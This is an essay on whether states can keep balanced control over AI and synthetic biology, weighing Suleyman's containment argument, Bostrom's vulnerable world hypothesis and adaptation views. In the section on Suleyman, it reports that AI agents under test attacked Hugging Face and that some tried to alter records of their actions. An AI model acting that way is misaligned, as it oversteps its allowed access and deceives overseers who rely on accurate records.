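# Whether governments can keep balanced control of AI and biotechnology

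## What it means for a state to control a technology

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology, the design and construction of DNA and living organisms, may both be "transformative technologies", meaning technologies that change economies and the distribution of power on the scale of industrialisation. Both are becoming cheaper, more powerful and easier to copy. If a government leaves them alone, a few people may use them to kill many others. Strict control might prevent this, but the same inspectors and databases could also end everyone else's freedom. Balanced control is strong enough to prevent mass harm and limited enough to leave a free society intact. Writers on AI and biotechnology disagree about whether any government can maintain it, and their disagreement draws on older ideas about what a state is and why governments so often regulate late.

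### Force and state capacity

In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on the "legitimate use of physical force" within its territory. Private violence still occurs in every country, but other people and institutions have a right to use force only as far as the state permits, as when the law allows self-defence. AI and biotechnology could make this monopoly harder to maintain. If a handful of people could do as much damage as an army, a state might be unable to enforce its legal claim.

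A state's claim to control a technology means little without state capacity, which is a government's practical ability to learn what is happening, decide what to do, and carry out its decisions. *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2022) traces the idea to the sociologist Michael Mann, who wrote of a central state's capacity to "penetrate its territories and logistically implement decisions". Scholars usually measure state capacity by tax revenue, which is almost half of national income in western and northern Europe and less than a tenth in many countries of sub-Saharan Africa.

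A state can have good information and still lack the capacity to act on it. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a field evaluation of a fraud-detection system in a tax department. The software flagged firms as fraudulent, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. Follow-up was still slow and inconsistent because the department had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings.

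A state with enough capacity can do five broad things with a technology:

- Ban it. Governments one after another outlawed lead in petrol for cars; Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.
- License it. In the United States a company needs the approval of the Food and Drug Administration before it may sell a new medicine.
- Monitor it. Airliners carry transponders that transmit their identity and altitude to air traffic controllers.
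- Punish misuse. Anyone may buy a computer, and a person who uses one to break into a bank's systems commits a crime.
- Take it over. Britain bought out its private telegraph companies in 1870 and handed the network to the Post Office.

Governments mostly combine measures such as licensing and punishment, which differ largely in when they act. Licensing can stop a dangerous product before anyone is hurt, but it also delays safe ones. Punishment doesn't burden honest users, but it comes after the harm. That is tolerable for bank fraud but much less so for an epidemic, and prison doesn't deter an attacker who expects to die. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, uses the word "containment" for the ability to monitor, limit and if necessary stop a technology at any stage of its development or use.

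### The narrow corridor

A government can also use each of these powers against its own citizens. Acemoglu and Robinson built a general theory around that fact in their book *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). *The Narrow Corridor to Liberty*, their lecture based on the book, graphs the power of the state on the vertical axis and the power of society on the horizontal one. The power of the state covers both what its institutions can do and how far the elites who run them can dominate everyone else. Society means the non-elites, whose power lies in norms against political hierarchy and in their ability to organise from below, preferably through lasting institutions.

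Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call a state that dominates its society a "despotic Leviathan", after the monster that Thomas Hobbes used as his image of the sovereign in 1651. Their usual example is China. They call it an "absent Leviathan" when society is strong and the state barely exists, as among the Tiv of Nigeria, who used accusations of witchcraft to bring down men who had gathered too much power. In an interview with Prospect, Robinson put Yemen and Lebanon in much the same category. The corridor lies between the two, where state and society are both strong and each checks the other. Acemoglu and Robinson place the "shackled Leviathan" of countries such as the United States and Britain there.

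Statelessness counts as a loss of liberty here because the argument uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of liberty, in which the opposite of freedom is dominance, or living at the mercy of someone else, whether or not that person is an official. In getAbstract's *The Emergence of Liberty Is Perhaps Even More Surprising than Economic Growth*, Acemoglu says that stateless societies are often fairly peaceful, but that they keep the peace through a "cage of norms", a strict set of obligations and ranks that people can hardly escape. By Pettit's definition, a group that could threaten a city with an engineered virus would take away its inhabitants' liberty as surely as a secret police would.

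No constitution settles the balance permanently. Officials keep trying to loosen the controls on them, some groups in society keep trying to weaken the law, and new problems add to the state's work. Acemoglu and Robinson call the resulting race the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. When the state takes on a task, society has to become better at watching it. Their favourite example is Sweden in the 1930s. During the Depression, a coalition of workers and farmers, later joined by parts of business, expanded both the state and society's control over it. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that the growth of the welfare state would lead to serfdom. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that his remedy was wrong, and that a society should match the state's new powers with power of its own and need not refuse them. They add that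 this is difficult to do.

Their 2022 article turns the story into a formal model. Elites invest in state capacity, citizens invest in their capacity for collective action, and each side uses its capacity in a contest to set policy. Building capacity takes more effort below a certain threshold than above it, so small initial differences can grow into large ones. The result is a despotic state, a weak state or an "inclusive" one. The inclusive state ends up with the most capacity, because elites who already dominate have little reason to build more. This contradicts the political scientist Samuel Huntington's older view that a strong state comes first, under powerful leaders, and democracy follows. If the model is right, a government can be both effective and answerable.

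The model also implies that one shock can push different countries in different directions. In this account, the collapse of the Soviet Union moved Poland into the corridor and Russia into despotism, and left Tajikistan with a weak state. The effect of a new technology on liberty therefore depends on where a country stands when the technology arrives, so the model gives no general forecast. Bullock and colleagues list technological change among the forces that keep the corridor narrow, and think advanced AI could push a country out on either side.

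The article's historical evidence is a comparison of Prussia, Switzerland and Montenegro, which illustrate the model's three outcomes. The processes it describes took generations; the Swiss Confederation, for example, dates from 1291. These cases make it plausible that a strong state and a free society can grow together, but they are weak evidence that citizens can build new checks within a few years, as they would need to do with a fast-moving technology.

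In the corridor's terms, control is balanced when the state can find and stop people who would use AI or biology for mass harm, and someone outside the executive can see how officials use each power acquired for that purpose and stop them. The form of a control therefore matters as much as its strength. Sweden raised low incomes partly by intervening in wages, which economists regard as less efficient than taxing and redistributing. Acemoglu and Robinson defend the choice, arguing that it left the state with less to administer and so made the state easier to control. For similar reasons, a government might inspect a few laboratories or chip factories closely and leave everyone's messages unread, even if reading the messages would catch more people.

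### Acting too early and acting too late

Around 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a timing problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, a government could still change its course easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are clear, firms and users depend on the technology and resist interference. A legislature in 1900 could have imposed almost any rule on cars but had no reason to think about smog. By 1970 smog was widely known, but whole cities depended on driving. *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience* (2010) points out that Collingridge did not treat the dilemma as final and proposed ways to keep a technology controllable.

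Regulation has worked for some technologies, although the dilemma, taken literally, implies that it would be futile. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, finds that governments have done well where a new technology causes harm by a familiar route, as when a new kind of factory emits known pollutants. They have also done well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where possible accidents are hard to foresee but competent organisations run a limited number of standardised or closely watched systems and can build in several layers of backup. Governments have struggled with harms that arise in new ways or depend on how people respond to an invention, and with capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and hard to define.

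General-purpose AI fits that last description almost exactly. Synthetic biology is a more mixed case. Infection is a familiar mechanism, so governments know fairly well what to fear, but the relevant work can be done in a great many laboratories. According to the article, regulators usually start late and catch up, but this counts as success only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. A new pathogen that has spread around the world may be permanent, unlike smog, which clears when exhausts are cleaner.

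The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law and institutions that govern it. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert devoted a book to it, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which includes synthetic biology among its examples. Marchant attributes the problem both to the pace of innovation and to a slowdown in the law, as legislatures deadlock, agencies struggle to revise old rules, and courts take years. As a result, some activities fall under obsolete rules and others under none. He cites a suit at the European Court of Human Rights to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, on the ground that it might destroy the Earth. The court refused to delay the start, and a spokesperson said a decision on the merits could take several years.

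Collingridge's dilemma is worth distinguishing from the pacing problem, though some writers combine them. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, treats the dilemma as a matter of pacing, and the encyclopedia entry *Collingridge dilemma* quotes the policy writer Adam Thierer as saying that it restates the pacing problem with more emphasis on its social causes. If a parliament could pass any law in an afternoon, the pacing problem would largely disappear, but Collingridge's dilemma would remain because the members would not know what to enact while it was still easy to act. Even if everyone foresaw the harm exactly, a slow parliament would still act too late. Early testing and designs that people can later undo help with ignorance, but dealing with slowness requires quicker institutions or a slower technology.

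### Uranium, model files and DNA

States have so far kept nuclear weapons out of private hands, and the physical properties of uranium have made this much easier. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, while weapons designers generally want around 90 per cent. Enriching it to that level usually takes thousands of centrifuges, a large plant to house them, and parts that few firms make. Inspectors can also detect missing uranium by weighing what remains in a store.

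A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters fills about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit internet connection. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so its owner may never notice a theft, and police who seize one copy cannot tell how many others exist. Models with open weights don't need to be stolen, because their developers publish the file. Running a model of this size takes expensive chips, and training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes a very large data centre. Making a frontier model for the first time is therefore a little like enriching uranium, because both require scarce equipment, but the finished model can be copied without that equipment.

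Governments can control synthetic DNA only in part. A customer sends a company a sequence as text, and the company makes the DNA and ships it, so a government can ask the company who is ordering what. But a vial of dangerous DNA looks like any other, its design can be emailed, and a working virus, unlike enriched uranium, can replicate. Having the DNA is still far from having a virus, because the remaining steps take laboratory skill.

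### How fast AI is moving

The most widely quoted measure of AI progress is the "time horizon" published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes 50 per cent of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025. It estimates that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with more than six months over the whole period since 2019. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) estimates a doubling time of a little over four months, based on an 80 per cent success rate.

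These numbers describe tasks that a model completes only half the time, which is too unreliable for unsupervised work. Most of METR's tasks are also software work with a clear test of success. A correction in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to a fifth. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that limit.

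Another test shows a steeper rise. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reports that the best score of any leading model at the launch was 0.5 per cent. In September the foundation reported a score of 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its standard set-up. Practical effects lag behind test scores, though. Bullock and colleagues attribute the lag to unpredictable real conditions, old computer systems and a shortage of people who can install new ones, all of which slow down criminals as well as civil servants. Even so, the pacing problem looks severe on these figures. If the length of the tasks that models can handle kept doubling every four months, it would grow 64-fold in the two years a law might take to pass.

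## The argument that every available policy leads to a bad outcome

In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman and the writer Michael Bhaskar fear that balanced control of AI and synthetic biology may be impossible for any government. They expect one of three bad outcomes. Catastrophe means mass harm, such as an engineered pandemic, after dangerous tools become available to everyone. Dystopia means a state that watches everybody to prevent a catastrophe. Stagnation means the decline of a society that gives the technologies up. Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, benefits if people think AI matters, a bias he admits in the book. Four years earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had reached a related conclusion with a more abstract argument.

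### The argument in seven premises

Suleyman and Bhaskar make their case over fourteen chapters, with a good deal of history and anecdote. Stripped down, it has seven premises:

1. Useful technologies become cheaper and easier to use, and so they spread.
2. AI and synthetic biology have four features that resist containment: a few people can do great harm with them, they improve fast, they have many uses, and they increasingly act without a person in charge.
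3. Rivalry between states, profit and the open culture of research give so many people a reason to continue that nobody can stop.
4. Containment depends mainly on the state, which is already weak and which these technologies will weaken further.
5. If the technologies stay open to everyone, someone will sooner or later cause a catastrophe with them.
6. Control strict enough to prevent this would require watching everyone, which is a dystopia.
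7. A society that refuses the technologies will stagnate, and stagnant societies tend to collapse.

If all seven hold, every policy open to a government leads sooner or later to catastrophe, dystopia or stagnation.

The evidence for the first premise is historical. Suleyman (2024), in *Containment for AI*, notes that Johannes Gutenberg had the only printing press in Europe in the 1440s, and that fifty years later there were about 1,000. Carl Benz sold 69 cars in the eight years after he built his first one, and the world now has more than two billion internal combustion engines. Suleyman calls nuclear weapons "a very partial and uneasy exception", because states still keep thousands of warheads and have had many near-accidents with them. Once an invention spreads, its maker also loses control over how people use it. In an excerpt from the book, *From the Page* (2025), Suleyman writes that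 Thomas Edison meant the phonograph for recording thoughts and helping the blind, and was horrified that most people wanted to play music on it.

Suleyman bases his claim about the power of small groups partly on a seminar he attended shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. A professor there said that a DNA synthesiser cost a few tens of thousands of dollars, that anyone with graduate-level training in biology could use one, and that a single person probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". Most of the audience refused to believe it. Suleyman calls this reaction "pessimism aversion" and thinks it is common among people who run technology companies and governments.

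The other features in the second premise make it hard to write rules. In their own summary of *The Coming Wave*, Bhaskar and Suleyman note that AI models went from hundreds of millions of parameters to trillions in a few years, so a rule based on today's models soon goes out of date. Banning a technology with many uses also blocks the good ones, since a model that can help design a poison can also help design a medicine. An autonomous system may do something that none of its users asked for, and then it isn't obvious who should be held legally responsible.

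The fourth premise rests on what Suleyman and Bhaskar call the "grand bargain". Citizens obey the state and accept its monopoly on force, and in return they expect security, public services, and the benefits of new technology without the worst side effects. Suleyman and Bhaskar think this bargain is already fragile and expect cyberattacks, misinformation, lost jobs and accidents to damage it further, so that citizens would trust the state less just when they most needed its protection. They also expect the same technologies to strengthen authoritarian governments and very large companies.

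Suleyman and Bhaskar concede that any one disaster may be unlikely, but they think the chances add up as the tools get cheaper. They also doubt that a ban would happen, because the technologies are worth too much to the states and companies that would have to give them up. Their first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and their thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible", and Suleyman writes that he would like nothing better than to be wrong. Their conclusion is therefore best read as a forecast that leaves a small chance of avoiding a bad outcome.

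### The narrow path and the ten steps

Suleyman and Bhaskar call that escape the "narrow path", a balance between openness and closure that avoids both catastrophe and dystopia. The phrase recalls Acemoglu and Robinson's narrow corridor, and Suleyman has borrowed their term "shackled Leviathan" for the kind of state he wants to preserve. A country can stay in the corridor as its state grows stronger if its society does too, whereas the path narrows every year whatever society does, because the technology keeps getting cheaper and more powerful.

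The book ends with ten steps toward containment, which start with the technology itself and work outwards:

1. Fund technical safety on the scale of the Apollo programme, for both AI and biology.
2. Audit AI models and laboratories, so that outsiders can check whether safety measures work.
3. Use choke points, such as the supply of advanced chips, to slow development and buy time.
4. Bring critics into the companies, so that people who worry about the technology help to build it.
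5. Change the structure of companies so that they pursue more than profit.
6. Have governments license and monitor the technology, and build some of it themselves so that officials understand it.
7. Negotiate treaties comparable to those on nuclear weapons.
8. Create a culture in which researchers admit failures openly.
9. Build popular movements that demand control.
10. Make the other nine measures fit together.

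In *Containment for AI*, Suleyman describes the goal of containment as keeping the technology safe and under control, with people still able to say no to it in extreme cases. He has never intended containment to stop AI.

Suleyman's worries have changed since the book. In 2023 they were mostly about what people would do with the technology. In *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, an interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that the main threat to the nation-state was the spread of power to small groups, though he thought the abuse of centralised power was equally bad. He dismissed talk of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) as a distraction in policy debates. He thought AI systems that pursued their own aims might become a real concern in eight to twelve years.

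Two years later Suleyman was planning for superintelligence. In Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he describes provable containment and alignment as the urgent challenge of the century. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people set for it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft AI, Suleyman* (2026), about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, and some tried to alter records of their actions. By September Suleyman was warning of a "catastrophic threat to human civilization", a phrase in the headline of TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic* (2026).

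His proposals also became more specific. Microsoft adopted a code of conduct with independent checks, thresholds based on the computing power used in training, and a requirement that people can read the messages AI models send to each other. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) reports his view that the leading companies should coordinate on safety and tell third parties how capable their models are. In a CNBC interview, he defended regulation as a normal stage in the life of any trusted product (*Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls*, Financial Express, 2026). At the end of November, he told Axios, "If we can't align it we should not build it" (*Microsoft executives draw a red line*, The News International, 2026).

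That last position fits awkwardly with the book. If companies can decline to build systems they cannot align, the incentives in the third premise are weaker than Suleyman and Bhaskar thought. Companies would also be refusing to build only some systems, and a society could give up a few dangerous ones without stagnating. Suleyman might answer that he is now saying what companies ought to do, while the book predicts what they will do.

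### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, because inventors have rarely known a ball's colour before drawing it.

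He illustrates this by imagining that nuclear weapons were easy to make. Real ones need uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce. In his example, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by running an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Some people in every large population would do it, and cities might not survive. Nobody in the early 1930s could have known that nuclear weapons would be hard to make.

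Bostrom calls this case, in which ordinary individuals gain the power of mass destruction, a Type-1 vulnerability. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful states have both the means to devastate civilisation and a reason to do it, for example because whoever strikes first wins. In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do a little damage that adds up to a disaster, as with much more severe global warming. He adds a Type-0 vulnerability, in which a technology has a hidden danger and its inventors accidentally cause a disaster.

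He hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today). The default condition has three parts. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone abhors. The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require all states to cooperate. And motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

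Bostrom considers four ways to avoid catastrophe. The first is to restrict technology. He rejects a general halt as impractical and harmful, but favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This may not be enough, because one country can develop what the others have given up. The second is to change people's motives. But if nuclear weapons were easy to make, halving the number of would-be attackers would hardly help, since the other half could still destroy every city. The third is preventive policing, which a Type-1 vulnerability requires because punishment comes too late. The fourth is global governance. A national police force cannot stop its own government from launching a first strike, so a Type-2a vulnerability requires an authority above states. Type-1 may require one too, since a single country that fails to police its territory exposes all the others.

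He endorses these measures only conditionally. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, humanity has a strong reason to want preventive policing and global governance, and the more probable the hypothesis is, the stronger that reason becomes. He weighs this against the danger that the same powers could protect a tyranny from revolt. He gives no final verdict, though he takes the idea seriously enough to estimate the cost of a device that would monitor everyone on Earth.

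Bostrom and Suleyman agree about the danger from small groups but disagree about surveillance. Suleyman counts universal surveillance as one of the disasters. Bostrom considers it a dangerous remedy that could be worth having if the alternative is devastation, and he thinks whether it becomes a dystopia depends on who controls it.

### One attacker in a million

Simple arithmetic shows why both of them worry about rare attackers. Suppose a million people could cause a mass-casualty event, and one in a million of them tries each year, for an average of one attempt a year. If the attempts are independent and all succeed, the chance of at least one event in a given year is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63 per cent. It is less than 100 per cent because some years will have two or three attempts and others none.

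Controls reduce the number of attempts that get through. Let *N* be the number of people who could do it, *p* the share of them who try each year, *q* the share of attempts that would work if nobody interfered, and *s* the share that someone stops. The expected number of events per year is then

λ = *N* × *p* × *q* × (1 − *s*),

and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ). To hold that chance to 1 per cent a year, λ must be about 0.01, so someone must stop about 99 per cent of attempts. To hold it to 1 per cent over a whole century, λ must be about 0.0001 a year, and the share rises to about 99.99 per cent. The table keeps *p* at one in a million and varies the other inputs.

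| People who could do it | Attempts that would work | Yearly chance without controls | Share to stop for 1% a year | Share to stop for 1% a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | all | 1% | none | 99% |
| 1 million | one in ten | 10% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1 million | all | 63% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 100 million | all | nearly 100% | 99.99% | 99.9999% |

Only the product of the inputs matters. A policy that cuts the number of capable people to a tenth does as much good as one that raises the share stopped from 90 to 99 per cent. The number of capable people is the most uncertain input. It depends on how much a tool increases a person's ability to do harm, known as uplift, which researchers have only begun to measure.

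Airliner crashes give some support to the figure of one in a million for people who try. The world has a few hundred thousand airline pilots, nearly all of whom could kill a planeload of people. Since the early 1990s, investigators have attributed about five airliner crashes to deliberate acts by pilots, or a little under one pilot in a million per year. But pilots are a screened group. Most of these cases also seem to have been suicides, so the figure for people who want to kill strangers on a much larger scale could be far lower.

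The share of attempts stopped depends on more than the police. An attempt also fails if a DNA company refuses the order or an AI model declines to help, and a vaccine may prevent an outbreak from becoming a catastrophe. Two independent barriers that each stop 90 per cent of attempts would together stop 99 per cent, and four would stop 99.99 per cent. In practice the barriers would be only partly independent, since an attacker with stolen university credentials might get past both the DNA company's checks and the laboratory's. Even so, a state could stop a high share of attempts with several imperfect measures, most of which don't involve reading anyone's messages.

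The sum also leaves out how bad an event is. A yearly attack that killed a thousand people would be horrible, but traffic accidents kill more than a million people a year worldwide without ending civilisation. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is about a billion deaths. A high probability of some attack is therefore weak evidence that openness ends in catastrophe, unless attackers can also kill on that scale.

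### Testing the premises

Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs (2024), in *AI's Wave*, find most of Suleyman's case for the difficulty of containment compelling, but they expect historians of technology to call the wave metaphor simplistic. Some technologies have not spread as the metaphor suggests. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, eight decades after the first test. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but there is still no convincing evidence that anyone has cloned a person. Airlines stopped supersonic passenger flights in 2003. The best reply is that few people wanted a cloned child or could pay for Concorde, whereas almost every company and government wants AI. The premise that a technology will spread is reasonable if the technology is both cheap and useful, but it doesn't establish how fast. A government has far more chances to act if the spread takes thirty years than if it takes three.

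The four features apply unevenly. An AI model is far easier to copy than a virus is to make. A technology with many uses can also be used for defense as well as attack. For example, an AI model that finds flaws in software can help the people who repair it. An unnamed professor's remark at Suleyman's seminar is poor evidence for the figure of a billion deaths, which matters so much to the argument, though the professor may have been right.

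People can make the third premise true by believing it. Wiblin asked Suleyman in 2023 why he was building one of the world's largest supercomputers while calling for a slowdown. Suleyman replied that others would develop the models whether or not he took part. A reader commented under the interview that only four or five companies were then in the race, and that their heads could at least try to agree on a slower pace. Financial Express reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of frontier models in September 2026, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. So the incentives don't prevent executives from asking for restraint, but whether they prevent companies from slowing down will depend on what the companies do when a rival pulls ahead.

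In a review of *The Coming Wave* for the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025) accept that containment is hard but object to the role Suleyman gives the state. They argue that if anyone can eventually use what American or Chinese laboratories invent, no single country can contain it. They conclude that states must give up some sovereignty to cooperate, and that arguing for a stronger nation-state works against this. Suleyman's seventh step calls for treaties, so the disagreement is mostly about whether strong states are likely to sign and obey them.

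The fourth premise is also hard to reconcile with the sixth. If states are becoming too weak to control a technology, they may also be too weak to watch everyone. Suleyman and Bhaskar can answer that the same technologies make surveillance cheaper, and that different countries will fail in different ways. A state that already has cameras and informers everywhere might become a dystopia, while one that can barely collect taxes might be unable to prevent a catastrophe. This answer is sensible, but it replaces a single prediction for all countries with several, which depend on each country's existing institutions.

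Whether a bad outcome is certain "sooner or later" also depends on how the risk changes over time. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to 63 per cent over a century and approaches certainty if it continues for ever. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the total stays below 10 per cent however long one waits. Suleyman and Bhaskar assume that the risk grows because attackers get better tools every year. Defenders get better tools too, so whether the risk grows depends on which side improves faster.

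Catastrophe, dystopia and stagnation may not be the only possible outcomes, because each is a matter of degree, and most countries have had a little of all three most of the time. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and many governments restricted movement more than almost anyone would have expected a year earlier, then lifted the restrictions. One outcome can also lead to another. A bad attack would probably increase public support for surveillance, and Suleyman and Bhaskar expect some dystopias to begin this way. They consider stagnation the least likely of the three because they think nobody will manage a lasting ban, so they mainly fear having to choose between catastrophe and dystopia.

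The weakest part of the argument is the claim that stagnation would be a disaster. Suleyman and Bhaskar say that technologically stagnant societies have tended to collapse, but ancient Egypt lasted about three thousand years with very slow technical change. Their claim that a crowded, ageing and warming world needs new medicines and energy sources is stronger. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offered another reason in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020). In his model, a richer society spends more on safety, so slower growth can prolong a dangerous period. Both reasons count against halting technology in general, but they have little bearing on a narrow ban, such as one on publishing the weights of a model that can design viruses.

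Many policies lie between full openness and total surveillance, including narrow bans and Suleyman's own ten steps. The strict form of the argument therefore depends on showing that such policies will fail. Mitcham and Fuchs come close to saying that Suleyman's will, calling many of his steps "deeply naive and unrealistic". They argue that putting a man on the Moon was a hard engineering problem with a clear finish, while a worldwide safety programme is more like the effort to end poverty, where people disagree even about what success would be. They also object that Suleyman keeps saying what "we" must do when no such "we" exists, and they doubt that leadership from America or the European Union could produce rules for the whole world.

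Suleyman concedes the point about "we" in the book and replies that people will have to build one. A better defence is that the steps can help without succeeding completely. In the arithmetic above, an audit system that halves the number of workable attacks is worth having even if nobody signs a treaty. Mitcham and Fuchs regard the proposals on regulation and treaties as less far-fetched than the rest, because legislators in Europe and America had begun to act on them. Their criticism seriously weakens the hope that the ten steps will add up to full containment, but it gives less support to the claim that governments have only bad options.

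Bostrom's version is harder to refute and harder to use because it sets no date. Drawing a thousand more white balls would not show that the urn contains no black one. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to the technological determinism in this kind of reasoning. They find it odd to consider stopping a dangerous technology too difficult, yet treat surveillance of the whole world as more practical. Bostrom can reply that enforcing a ban against individuals would also take policing. That reply works for technology that anyone can build in a garage, but it is much weaker for frontier AI or advanced chips, which only a few companies can make.

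In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim argues that modern societies depend on complex, closely connected systems, such as power grids and supply chains, that could fail together without any black ball. Extra policing would do little about such a failure, while spare capacity and backup systems would help with both accidents and attacks. His argument is compatible with Bostrom's, but it suggests that a government that spent everything on finding lone attackers would be preparing for only one kind of disaster.

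### Mallaby's trilemma

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* (2026), the journalist and Council fellow Sebastian Mallaby uses the phrase "AI trilemma" differently, to describe a conflict among three aims of American policymakers: staying ahead of China, calming an anxious public and keeping innovation alive. Strict testing before release, for instance, might reassure the public, but it would also slow companies down and could let Chinese rivals catch up.

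Suleyman lists three disasters and claims that a society will suffer at least one of them. Mallaby lists things worth having, and a government that handles the conflict between them badly gets less of each than it could. It might lose an election or part of its technical lead, which is much less serious than mass death or a police state. A government can also decide how much of one aim to give up for another, as governments do whenever they write a budget.

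Mallaby is accordingly much more hopeful about regulation. He wants a federal authority that can test frontier models and block unsafe ones, much as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. He says this isn't complicated, because training a frontier model takes huge clusters of chips that inspectors can easily find. He thinks the main thing missing has been political will. He blames the Biden administration for settling for voluntary commitments, and the Trump administration for dismantling even those and then improvising when Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to carry out serious cyberattacks.

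Mallaby's view of how the technology will spread, however, is close to Suleyman's. He puts China about eight months behind the American frontier, and argues that even if the gap grew to 12 or 15 months, a Chinese company would soon have a model as capable as Mythos. If the company released it with open weights, every criminal organisation could have it. Anthropic and OpenAI can cut off a customer who misuses their models, as they did during a cyberattack in Mexico, but no one can do this once a user has downloaded the weights. Testing by an American agency wouldn't prevent such a release, so Mallaby's simple formula addresses only part of the problem he describes.

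He also proposes an agreement between the United States and China to stop the most dangerous models from spreading, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Other countries would get access to AI, and their own means of switching it off, in return for responsible supervision. He would relax some American controls on chip exports to get China to agree, which means giving up part of the first aim in his trilemma. He thinks governments will eventually accept such a treaty, but is unsure whether they will do so before or after a disaster.

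## The view that governments and societies will adapt

A treaty like Mallaby's would try to keep dangerous models out of most people's hands. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should put most of their effort into coping with models that spread anyway. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they call AI "normal" because they expect it to change the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. That would give people time to adjust laws, workplaces and defences. If so, a government might avoid catastrophe without watching everyone or banning the technology.

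### Why a fast-moving technology can spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technical change into stages that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products. During diffusion, people and organisations change what they do to use the products. METR's time horizon measures progress in invention, but most of the economic effects come with diffusion, which depends on training, habits, contracts and law.

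Electricity is their main example. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign whole factories around the production line and change how they hired and trained workers.

Diffusion is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues examined about 50 uses of software that predicts what will happen to individual people, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. A sepsis prediction tool sold by the software company Epic shows why hospitals are cautious. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't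 help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the disease.

Even an organisation that adopts AI enthusiastically may not replace many workers. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. It has also hired 55 per cent more radiologists since 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training for the job.

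Chatbots seem to have spread much faster than electricity did. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they point out that this amounted to between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. In their September 2025 guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, they add that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users chose its "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after OpenAI released them. Both figures are now old. Electricity is also an imperfect guide, because factories needed new buildings to use it well, while an office worker can open a chatbot in a browser. But the argument depends only on organisations changing more slowly than software, and the evidence for that is good. A law that takes two years to pass may lag behind the newest model and still arrive before most hospitals or banks depend on that model.

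### Resilience and restriction

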